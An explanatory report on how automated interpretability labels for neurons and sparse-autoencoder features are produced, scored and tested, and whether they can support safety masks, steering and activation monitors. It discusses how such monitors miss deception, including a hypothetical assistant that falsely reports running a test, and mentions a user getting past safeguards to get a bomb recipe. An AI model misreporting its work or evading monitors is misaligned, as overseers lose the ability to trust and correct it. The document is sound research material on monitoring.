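# Are cheap automated explanations good enough to build AI safety controls on?

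## What does it mean to build a safety control on an explanation?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers design the training procedure but don't choose what the intermediate numbers represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They used to do this by hand, but now leave much of it to language models, which can cheaply write a one-line description of every part.

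Some safety tools act on these descriptions. A developer who wants a model to stop giving out bomb recipes can search the descriptions for "explosives" and switch off the matching parts of the model, or leave them running and have the system alert a person whenever they become active. A bad description can make either plan fail, but for different reasons. A short phrase can correctly describe what activates a part, which is what the alert relies on, and still be wrong about what the part does, which matters when switching it off.

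### Neurons, features and labels

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden units are called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when that number is positive, though in some newer models negative values matter too. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers work from (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So a neuron has an input side, which determines when it activates, and an output side, which determines how it affects the rest of the model. The architecture doesn't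 require the two sides to be about the same subject.

Many neurons also seem to activate on several unrelated things. The stock example, which Anthropic (2023) cited, is a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers introduced the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get round this. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations at some point, a vector x, as a sum of a few learned directions:

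x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of the f values, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any token. The directions are the SAE's features, and a feature is active when its f value is above zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

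Researchers disagree again about whether anyone needs SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. A reply the next month, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. Safety researchers currently work with neurons and with features, and the word "unit" covers both.

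A label is the short description that a language model, called the explainer, writes for a unit, usually after seeing texts that strongly activate the unit. For example, on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, GPT-4o-mini labeled one Llama 3 feature "phrases related to cost and expenditures". The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a label for a neuron in the much older GPT-2: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

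Nobody could write these explanations by hand for a whole model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in one version of GPT-2. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 442,368 neurons, according to the Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. A person who spent one minute on each of those 12 million would need about a hundred working years. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

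### Masks, steering, monitors and leads

A mask is a fixed set of units that an engineer switches off, or holds at a set value, to remove a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about bomb making, in which an imaginary SAE has only four features: mathematical notation, chemicals for explosives, military equipment for atomic bombs, and furniture. An engineer relying on the labels would select the explosives and atomic-bomb features. PISCES, the method illustrated, then edits the model's weights to suppress those features, which makes the removal permanent.

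Steering means raising or lowering a unit's activation while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The Neuron Persona Library steered single neurons of Qwen3-8B in both directions and asked the model "Who are you?" With one neuron pushed up, the model answered "I am a smallpox virus." Safety teams want to use steering for purposes such as making a model less inclined to flatter users.

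A monitor is a standing check that reads a model's activations as it runs, without changing its computation. When a reading passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert for a person or a program to act on. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a user has got past a model's safeguards and the model has started writing a bomb recipe. The monitor detects features for explosives activating features for potassium nitrate, pauses the output and calls for human review.

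Labels are also useful to people who only want to investigate a model. An investigator who suspects that a model has some hidden habit can search the labels for a related word and open the handful of units that match, treating each as a lead. Templeton and colleagues found their own searches much easier with automated labels, which they likened to variable names in a program. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons they chose partly by their automated descriptions helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

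To learn what a unit does, as opposed to when it activates, researchers have to run a causal test, which means changing the unit and measuring the effect. Steering can serve as a causal test, and so can ablation, in which the researcher replaces the unit's activation and measures how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists zero, the unit's average activation and its activation on a different input as the usual replacements. Causal tests take more resources than labels, which is why relying on labels alone is attractive.

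### Three claims in one phrase

The most natural way to read a label is as a claim about inputs: the unit activates when the text involves the concept. Input faithfulness is how well a label predicts which inputs activate the unit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) states the claim strictly, as activation on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. If that holds, an active unit is good evidence of the concept, and the unit doesn't miss cases. Templeton and colleagues tested whether four hand-picked features activated only on their concepts, with Claude 3 Opus grading roughly a thousand activations of each. Strong activations fit the description well and weak ones less well. They had more trouble measuring whether the features activated on all the relevant texts, and left most of that for later work.

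A label can also suggest an output claim, which is that changing the unit will change the model's output in a way that fits the description. Output faithfulness measures how far that is true. The input and output claims agree for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but they need not agree in general, because the explainer is often given only the texts that activate the unit. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be making the next word start with a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits either.

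Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" to the output both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention John. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered features whose labels were about an AI's disclaimers about itself. One model began writing in a contemplative voice, and the other began writing as a collective "we". The labels described when the features activated but gave little indication of what steering them would do.

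Strong activation is a poor guide to influence even within a single prompt. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the two rankings can differ a good deal.

The remaining claim, coverage, concerns a set of labels rather than a single one. Someone makes it when they search for a concept, collect the matching units and treat them as everything in the model that deals with the concept. It is the easiest claim to make without noticing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. A concept may also be spread across many features (one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest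 SAE became eleven in the largest) or have no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", active together, would be enough to identify New York City. Cirillo and colleagues warn that an SAE may not contain the concept that someone wants to suppress. A search through labels can't reveal that, because the missing concept has no label to find.

### A feature with the label "deception"

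Suppose that a company trains an SAE on its chat assistant, and the explainer labels one feature "deception". The explainer based the label on scenes from novels in which characters lie, reports of fraud trials and advice on spotting scams. These texts are about deception, but the company wants to know when the assistant lies to its users. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the deception features they found in Claude, noting that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone.

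The company first builds a monitor on the feature. This requires the input claim, and also the coverage claim if the monitor is to catch most lies. The output claim is irrelevant, since a feature that activated at the right times would be useful for monitoring even if it had no effect on the assistant's replies. This feature, however, activates at the wrong times. The monitor raises an alert when a user asks for help with a detective story, but not when the assistant reports, in flat technical prose, that it ran a test it never ran. Reviewers who see the word "deception" beside every alert may doubt the assistant before they doubt the feature. Even if the label were accurate, the assistant's lies about its own work might involve a different feature, with a label like "status updates", that nobody thought to monitor.

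Next, the company uses a mask to switch the feature off. For this to work, the output claim and the coverage claim must both be true, but what activates the feature hardly matters. If switching it off only makes the assistant worse at writing villains, the company has damaged its product without reducing the lying. If the feature does contribute to lies but ten others do too, those ten will still contribute. Both failures can go unnoticed. Barez and colleagues point out that interventions on a model's internals can stop working without raising an error, and that erasure methods such as PISCES may leave some of the capability recoverable with the right prompt. A monitor that read the same feature after the mask would always show zero, which is easy to mistake for success.

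Steering also depends on the output claim. Adding a behaviour doesn't require coverage, because one effective unit is enough, as with the bridge. But a company that wants a more honest assistant would turn "deception" down, so any unit it missed would again be a problem. If the label is false, steering may not affect honesty and may instead change something else, such as the assistant's willingness to talk about fraud. Engineers might not notice this if it only made an answer slightly more evasive in one conversation out of fifty, which is much less obvious than a model describing itself as a bridge.

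An investigator needs much less from an explanation than a safety control does. A fair chance that the input claim is true is enough, as long as the investigator then checks it. Someone looking for signs of dishonesty can open the "deception" feature, read the novels and the fraud trials, and move on after a few minutes. Even if only one such label in five led to something useful, the search would still be far better than opening features at random out of millions.

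A problem arises when a team treats a search that found nothing as a finding about the model. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that analyses 1,000 features, chosen for their relevance to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions may still be contributing to it. The team's conclusion relies on the coverage claim, which it never tested, instead of using labels only as leads. Barez and colleagues recommend that the team report which parts of the model it examined and that it found no deception there, without claiming that there is none.

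## How are cheap explanations produced and scored?

Most labels in use today come from a pipeline that Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023, or from a cheaper pipeline based on it. An explainer model writes labels for the neurons of a subject model, and a simulator model tests the labels. OpenAI used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject and GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator.

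### Label, simulate, correlate

The pipeline starts by finding texts that activate a neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most, because random texts led to worse labels. GPT-4 received the texts as lists of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short phrase to describe them.

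The simulator then works backwards. It gets the phrase and a text, without the real activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The pipeline averages over the possible numbers according to how likely the simulator finds each one, so a token with a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 5 gets an 8. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

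r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

One feature that EleutherAI uses as an illustration activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer misses the condition and writes "the word 'stop'", and the test text is "Don't stop at stop signs", with "Don't" counted as one token.

| | Don't | stop | at | stop | signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
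| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and those simulated from the broad label average 4. Multiplying the two deviations from these averages at each token and adding up the products gives 60. The squared deviations add up to 80 and 120, so r = 60/√(80 × 120), or about 0.61. Correlation ignores scale, so the more careful label scores a perfect 1 even though the simulated value was only half the real one.

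If the text had been "Don't stop believing in yourself", both labels would have scored 1. Like this one, texts that strongly activate a feature often contain nothing that would expose the mistake. EleutherAI therefore calls simulation biased towards recall, the share of activating texts that a label picks out. Simulation is a weaker test of precision, the share of picked-out texts that activate the feature.

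In practice, the correlation is calculated over the tokens of many texts at once. Neurons activate rarely, so random texts would give almost all zeros. OpenAI also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts. Most labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels, roughly one in 300, reached 0.8, and OpenAI admitted that most of the neurons they described were "not very interesting". People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

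OpenAI also designed a more expensive score, which takes the rest of the model into account. The experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the size of that movement, and D(average) is its size when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. A label scores 1 if it lets the simulator reproduce the neuron exactly, and 0 if the simulator does no better than the average. OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable stand-in for the ablation score. Despite its name, the ablation score doesn't test whether a label correctly describes the neuron's effect on the output. The simulator still predicts activations from the input text, so even the ambiguous label "full stops" could score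 1.

### Cheaper tests of the same label

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that SAE features don't need this much detail. A typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so a label mainly needs to separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't.

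Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, which EleutherAI released as the software library Delphi, shows the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. They found that including weak activations worked better than using only the strongest ones. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, which raised accuracy on one test from 0.74 to 0.93. But the wider sample can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food, it led to a vague phrase about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing, while the label from the strongest excerpts scored 0.89.

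In that test, called detection, the scorer is also a language model. It reads the label and five shuffled excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. The main experiments tested each label on 100 activating excerpts, spread evenly over the range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones.

Fuzzing works on single tokens. The scorer gets excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks in each excerpt fit the label. For a label about American football positions, marks around "tight end" would fit and marks around "about" would not.

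Surprisal scoring compares the probability a model assigns to an excerpt after the label with the probability it assigns after a filler phrase, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should raise the probability of activating excerpts more than that of other excerpts. Embedding scoring is even quicker. A small model turns the label and the excerpts into vectors and ranks the excerpts by their similarity to the label.

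Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels matched their excerpts. The costs below are for scoring each label on 100 excerpts. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for every method except embedding.

| Score | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 labels | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts every token's activation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
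| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether an excerpt activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Ranks excerpts by similarity to the label | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Compares the excerpt's probability with and without the label | not stated | 0.34 |

The lower simulation price depends on a shortcut that reads all the predictions in a single pass. The shortcut requires probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't reveal. Without it, simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000 for the same 100,000 labels.

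### When the scores disagree

Fuzzing matched the human ratings better than simulation did, at a fifth of the price or less. Fuzzing and simulation also rank labels similarly (a correlation of 0.75 over 800 labels), since both depend on finding the right token. The correlation with simulation is much lower for detection, at 0.44, and only 0.15 for surprisal.

Different scoring methods sometimes disagree sharply about the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the description, but many sentences contain such a verb without activating the feature. The detection score, which is worse than chance, is the better guide for anyone building a monitor from this label. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters,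 scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked link from other marked text but had trouble predicting which part of the link would be active.

A high fuzzing score may also hide a one-sided result. In its first trials, in July 2024, EleutherAI found that fuzzing worked on correctly marked excerpts and failed "utterly" on incorrectly marked ones. Calling a label "high-scoring" therefore means little without specifying which score was used and which excerpts it was calculated on.

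### Keeping the best of many labels

When scoring takes little compute, it is possible to write many labels for one neuron and keep the best. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first fine-tuned a model of the same size as a simulator, to predict activations directly, without a long prompt. For one neuron, the candidate labels included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond mainly to the letters "ab".

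Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for every label in the published database, which has separate labels for a neuron's positive and negative activations. They then used the labels from 8,000 neurons in the database to train an explainer with only 8 billion parameters, which scored higher than the GPT-4o-mini version it had learned from.

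On 100 random neurons, the database's labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels by an expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. OpenAI's average for GPT-2 had been 0.151, but much of that gap may come from the simulator rather than better labels. When Choi and colleagues scored the same labels with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, using OpenAI's prompting method, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. They also warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator links between wording and activations that a human reader would never draw. A label could then score well without informing the people who have to act on it.

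### Labels from a unit's effects

All the scores so far compare a label with activations. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring compares it with what the model writes. They take a prompt, cut it off at the first token where the feature activates, and let the model add up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. A scorer then estimates how probable the label z is as a description of what each continuation has more of:

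S = average of [ log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

A positive S means steering made the label more plausible. Strong enough steering can make almost any feature look clear, because the model will repeat itself. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the steering strength until the next-token probabilities have changed by a set amount.

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. But the fuzzing and intervention scores were for different labels, because for intervention scoring the explainer wrote new labels after seeing which next tokens the feature made more likely. The experiment therefore shows that some features with poor input labels can have good output labels, but not whether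 a feature's ordinary label predicts its effects.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested ordinary labels for this too, along with two quick ways of writing labels from outputs. One of them, VocabProj, doesn't run any text through the model. A language model ends with a matrix, W_U, that turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. VocabProj applies this last step directly to the vector v that the unit adds to the stream:

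w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally does just before this step. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens the unit promotes most directly, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The explainer writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. Because the calculation skips all the layers between the unit and the output, it can miss what those layers do with the vector. VocabProj's labels got better at describing outputs as layer depth increased.

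TokenChange runs the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, holds the unit at a high value, and records how much each vocabulary token's score changes on average. The explainer writes its label from the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. TokenChange is therefore a causal test, whereas VocabProj uses only the model's weights.

In one example, a feature activated on text about business and finance but promoted tokens about war. Neither description would make a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input labels with VocabProj labels for 100 features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, either the two labels described complementary aspects of the feature or the VocabProj label was more general.

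Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels on outputs by giving a judge model three sets of steered texts and asking which set came from the labelled feature. They tested labels on inputs by having a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, then comparing the average activations. Input labels usually beat output labels on the input test and lost to them on the output test, and labels that drew on both usually did best. Output methods can also describe a feature when no text is known to activate it. Using tokens found with these methods, the researchers activated 62% of a sample of apparently dead features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers. The methods will work poorly on features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

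### What labelling costs now

Current practice still looks much like the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which is old by the field's standards. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi as the two dominant systems. Neuronpedia carries labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote in OpenAI's original format of tokens and activations, and its server still runs an offshoot of Delphi's predecessor, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). The models used have changed more than the method. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers. Researchers are also training models specifically to write explanations, as in *SAEExplainer* (2026), which scores labels on both inputs and outputs. They are also building agents that run experiments before writing a label.

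Writing labels now costs little compared with scoring them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing at $200 for a million features with Llama 3.1 70B, or a fiftieth of a cent each. Scoring the same million labels by fuzzing, on 100 excerpts each, would cost $6,760. A team that skips scoring therefore saves about 97% of the combined cost, which may explain why so many labels are published without a score. Transluce's best-of-25 method cost more because it wrote and simulated many candidates. Writing cost $15,951 and simulation $5,174, for a total of 4.6 cents per neuron. Human checking is far more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 for three crowdworkers to check one label, with an expected error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlation.

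Gur-Arieh and colleagues count computing operations instead of dollars. Collecting activating texts for every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B took an estimated 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks too low for a whole model, because TokenChange has to amplify each neuron separately, whereas one pass over a collection of texts records every neuron's activations at once. By the rule of thumb the paper uses, amplifying each of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, far more than collecting the texts. TokenChange takes little compute for a shortlist of units, but VocabProj is better suited to a whole model.

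Teams that care only about safety can save money by labelling fewer features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and looked for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They wrote pairs of queries that differed only in whether a risky concept was present, and kept the features that activated on enough of the risky queries and few of the harmless ones. They published labels for 1,758 features.

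Weng and colleagues tested the labels with a simpler simulation, in which they split each text into eight segments and asked a reasoning model only whether the feature was active in each one. This cut the number of generated tokens by about 55%, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from token-by-token simulation. The method reduces the tokens needed to score labels, but not to write them. Scores also depended on which model wrote the labels, averaging 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. Weng and colleagues steered some of the features and saw effects that fitted the labels, but they say this was not a systematic causal test of the set.

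### What the scores leave out

Simulation, detection and fuzzing mostly contrast activating texts with random ones, and the two are too easy to tell apart. A hundred random excerpts may not contain the word "stop" even once, so the overly broad label from the example above could get a perfect score on detection as well. EleutherAI suggested finding harder cases among the texts that activate a feature's nearest neighbours. It also asked a model to write ten sentences to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. Excerpts of 32 tokens are also too short to show that a feature depends on something a page earlier, which could matter for a feature that tracks, say, whether the user has claimed to be a doctor.

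A scorer can also get good results for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing data for 500 GPT-2 features and found that 91.3% of activating examples peaked on the ninth token. A rule that simply favoured the centre of the excerpt reached a correlation of 0.73. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concluded that pipeline choices dominate the variation in scores, so it is risky to compare labels from two pipelines by their published scores.

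Intervention scoring and the judge's test of steered texts measure effects, but mainly those of amplifying a unit, and only over a few words. Amplification shows what a unit can make a model do, while the effect of a mask depends on what the unit does in ordinary use. A unit can have a striking effect when amplified but contribute little at its normal level.

None of the scores measures coverage, because each one starts from a unit that already has a label. Weng and colleagues found an example when they asked Qwen about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites. Three features that seemed to track adult content were active on most of the addresses but barely active on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently described it as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on features they hadn't observed, or that it only weakly associates the site with explicit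 content. Either way, a monitor on those three features would have missed the site, however well their labels scored.

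## How often are the explanations wrong?

There is no single error rate for automated explanations. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing bad labels, points out that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to compare a label with. To test a label, a researcher has to turn it into a prediction and choose texts on which the prediction could fail, and the result depends on both the prediction and the texts.

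Three studies tested labels on both a unit's inputs and its outputs. They used different models and tests, but all found that labels are often wrong about what activates a unit, and that a label that is right about this can't be relied on to be right about the unit's effects.

### The best labels in GPT-2

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons the year OpenAI released them. They drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. These were the highest-scoring labels and made up well under 1% of the total. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 of them, while OpenAI had reported "just over 1,000".

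The researchers held each label to the strict input claim, that the neuron is active on all and only the texts about the concept. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. To find activations that the label didn't cover, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the wrong and ambiguous ones. They then calculated two numbers for each label:

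precision = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron / all texts that activate the neuron

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and the F1 score (their harmonic mean) 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels contained information, but they were far from describing all and only the inputs that activate their neurons.

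Precision and recall are easy to misread here because Huang and colleagues use the label to predict the neuron's activity, while a monitor would use the neuron to detect the concept. Their precision is the share of real cases that the monitor would catch, so a monitor that raised an alert whenever one of these neurons was active would have missed 36% of the texts that fit the neuron's label. Their recall is the share of alerts that are true, so about half of the alerts would have been false.

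The hit rate is more likely than the share of true alerts to carry over to real use, because it depends only on texts about the concept. The share of true alerts also depends on how many other texts the monitor reads. Suppose a neuron is active on 64% of texts about explosives and on 1% of all other texts. Then 98% of the alerts are true if half of the texts are about explosives, but only 6% are true if one text in a thousand is. The recall of 0.50 therefore applies to the mixture of sentences in this test set, and a monitor reading ordinary traffic could do much better or much worse.

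In many of the mistakes, the label covered only some of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron had the label "days of the week", but it was inactive in a sentence that began with "Thursday" and active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". It seems to respond to certain things that follow "on", and days of the week are a common example. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on big changes. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic" instead of "negligible", and the neuron's activations had similar distributions for the two versions.

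Of the 100 labels with unexplained activations that they read through, at least six involved opposites of this kind. That is a small share, but it is a problem for safety work, because a neuron labelled "refusal" would be useless as a monitor if it were just as active when the model agreed to help. More often, the neuron also responded to another coherent concept, unrelated to the label. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

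Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous wording in the labels. It isn't clear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "related to pizza" could cover mozzarella or all Italian food. A tester has to settle such questions before counting errors, and the count will depend on the answers.

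Combining several neurons helped, though not mainly because of their labels. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples, on the activations of neurons with similar labels. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels added only 0.04. The researchers suspect that the larger groups already contained most of the relevant neurons.

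### A perfect score for a half-wrong label

All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test, but within this group the score didn't predict quality (its correlation with F1 was −0.1). A team therefore can't set a high threshold and trust every label that passes. The score may still help separate terrible labels from decent ones, since a weak correlation is less surprising when every score lies between 0.8 and 1.

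Huang and colleagues use a short calculation to explain how this can happen. OpenAI's score used ten texts for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. A neuron that activates only on "2000" might be given the label "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. If a tester writes equal numbers of sentences about the two years, the neuron will activate on half of them, for a precision of 0.50.

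In OpenAI's test, the five strongly activating texts all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activations there. The mistake can only show up if one of the random texts happens to contain "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the random texts does is about 0.5%. The label would therefore get a perfect score more than 99 times in 100, ignoring the chance that one of the strongly activating texts mentions both years. It would take about 700 random texts to have an even chance of including a "2001", whereas writing texts to fit the label exposes the error almost immediately.

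The same calculation applies to models other than GPT-2 and to more capable explainers. The rarer a concept is, the less likely random texts are to reveal that its label is too broad. Concepts that matter for safety, such as nerve agents or a model's plans to deceive, are rare in ordinary text.

### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues tested the output claim with a form of ablation that replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. The experimenter runs a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and substitutes it into the run on the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron may well respond to years, but the model isn't relying on it for this task.

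Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's answers in any task they tried, so they swapped groups. They sorted about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, 27% of the total, into six broad concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. For each concept they chose two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and made 256 pairs of prompts. They then swapped from 1% to 100% of the neurons, ranking them at random, by their labels and scores, or by correlation. The correlation ranking put first the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and least active on other tokens.

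Neurons chosen by correlation had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. On numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but far less than those chosen by correlation. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using these labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

The comparison was a little unfair to the labels, because the correlation method used the test prompts. A label like "numerical values" is also vague enough to cover both neurons that detect a number and neurons that compare two numbers, which might matter in different tasks. Still, the correlation method only requires measuring activations on relevant prompts, with no causal test, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. So activations can be a reasonable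 guide to which neurons matter for a task, but GPT-4's short summaries of the neurons left out most of that information.

### Two tests on 12,000 units

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) tested labels for a much larger set of more than 12,000 units from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most were SAE features, and 2,560 were neurons. The ordinary labels, which came mainly from Neuronpedia, were based on texts that activate each unit. The researchers compared these with labels produced with VocabProj and TokenChange, which use model outputs instead, and with combinations of the three methods.

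The input test is lenient because it compares only a unit's average activations on five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. If a unit is active only on "don't stop", the label "the word 'stop'" would pass as long as one of the five fitting sentences happened to include "don't stop". The output test is harder. The judge model had to pick out the set of 12 short texts produced by steering the unit at four strengths, two of them negative, after three openings such as "I think". It chose from three sets, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

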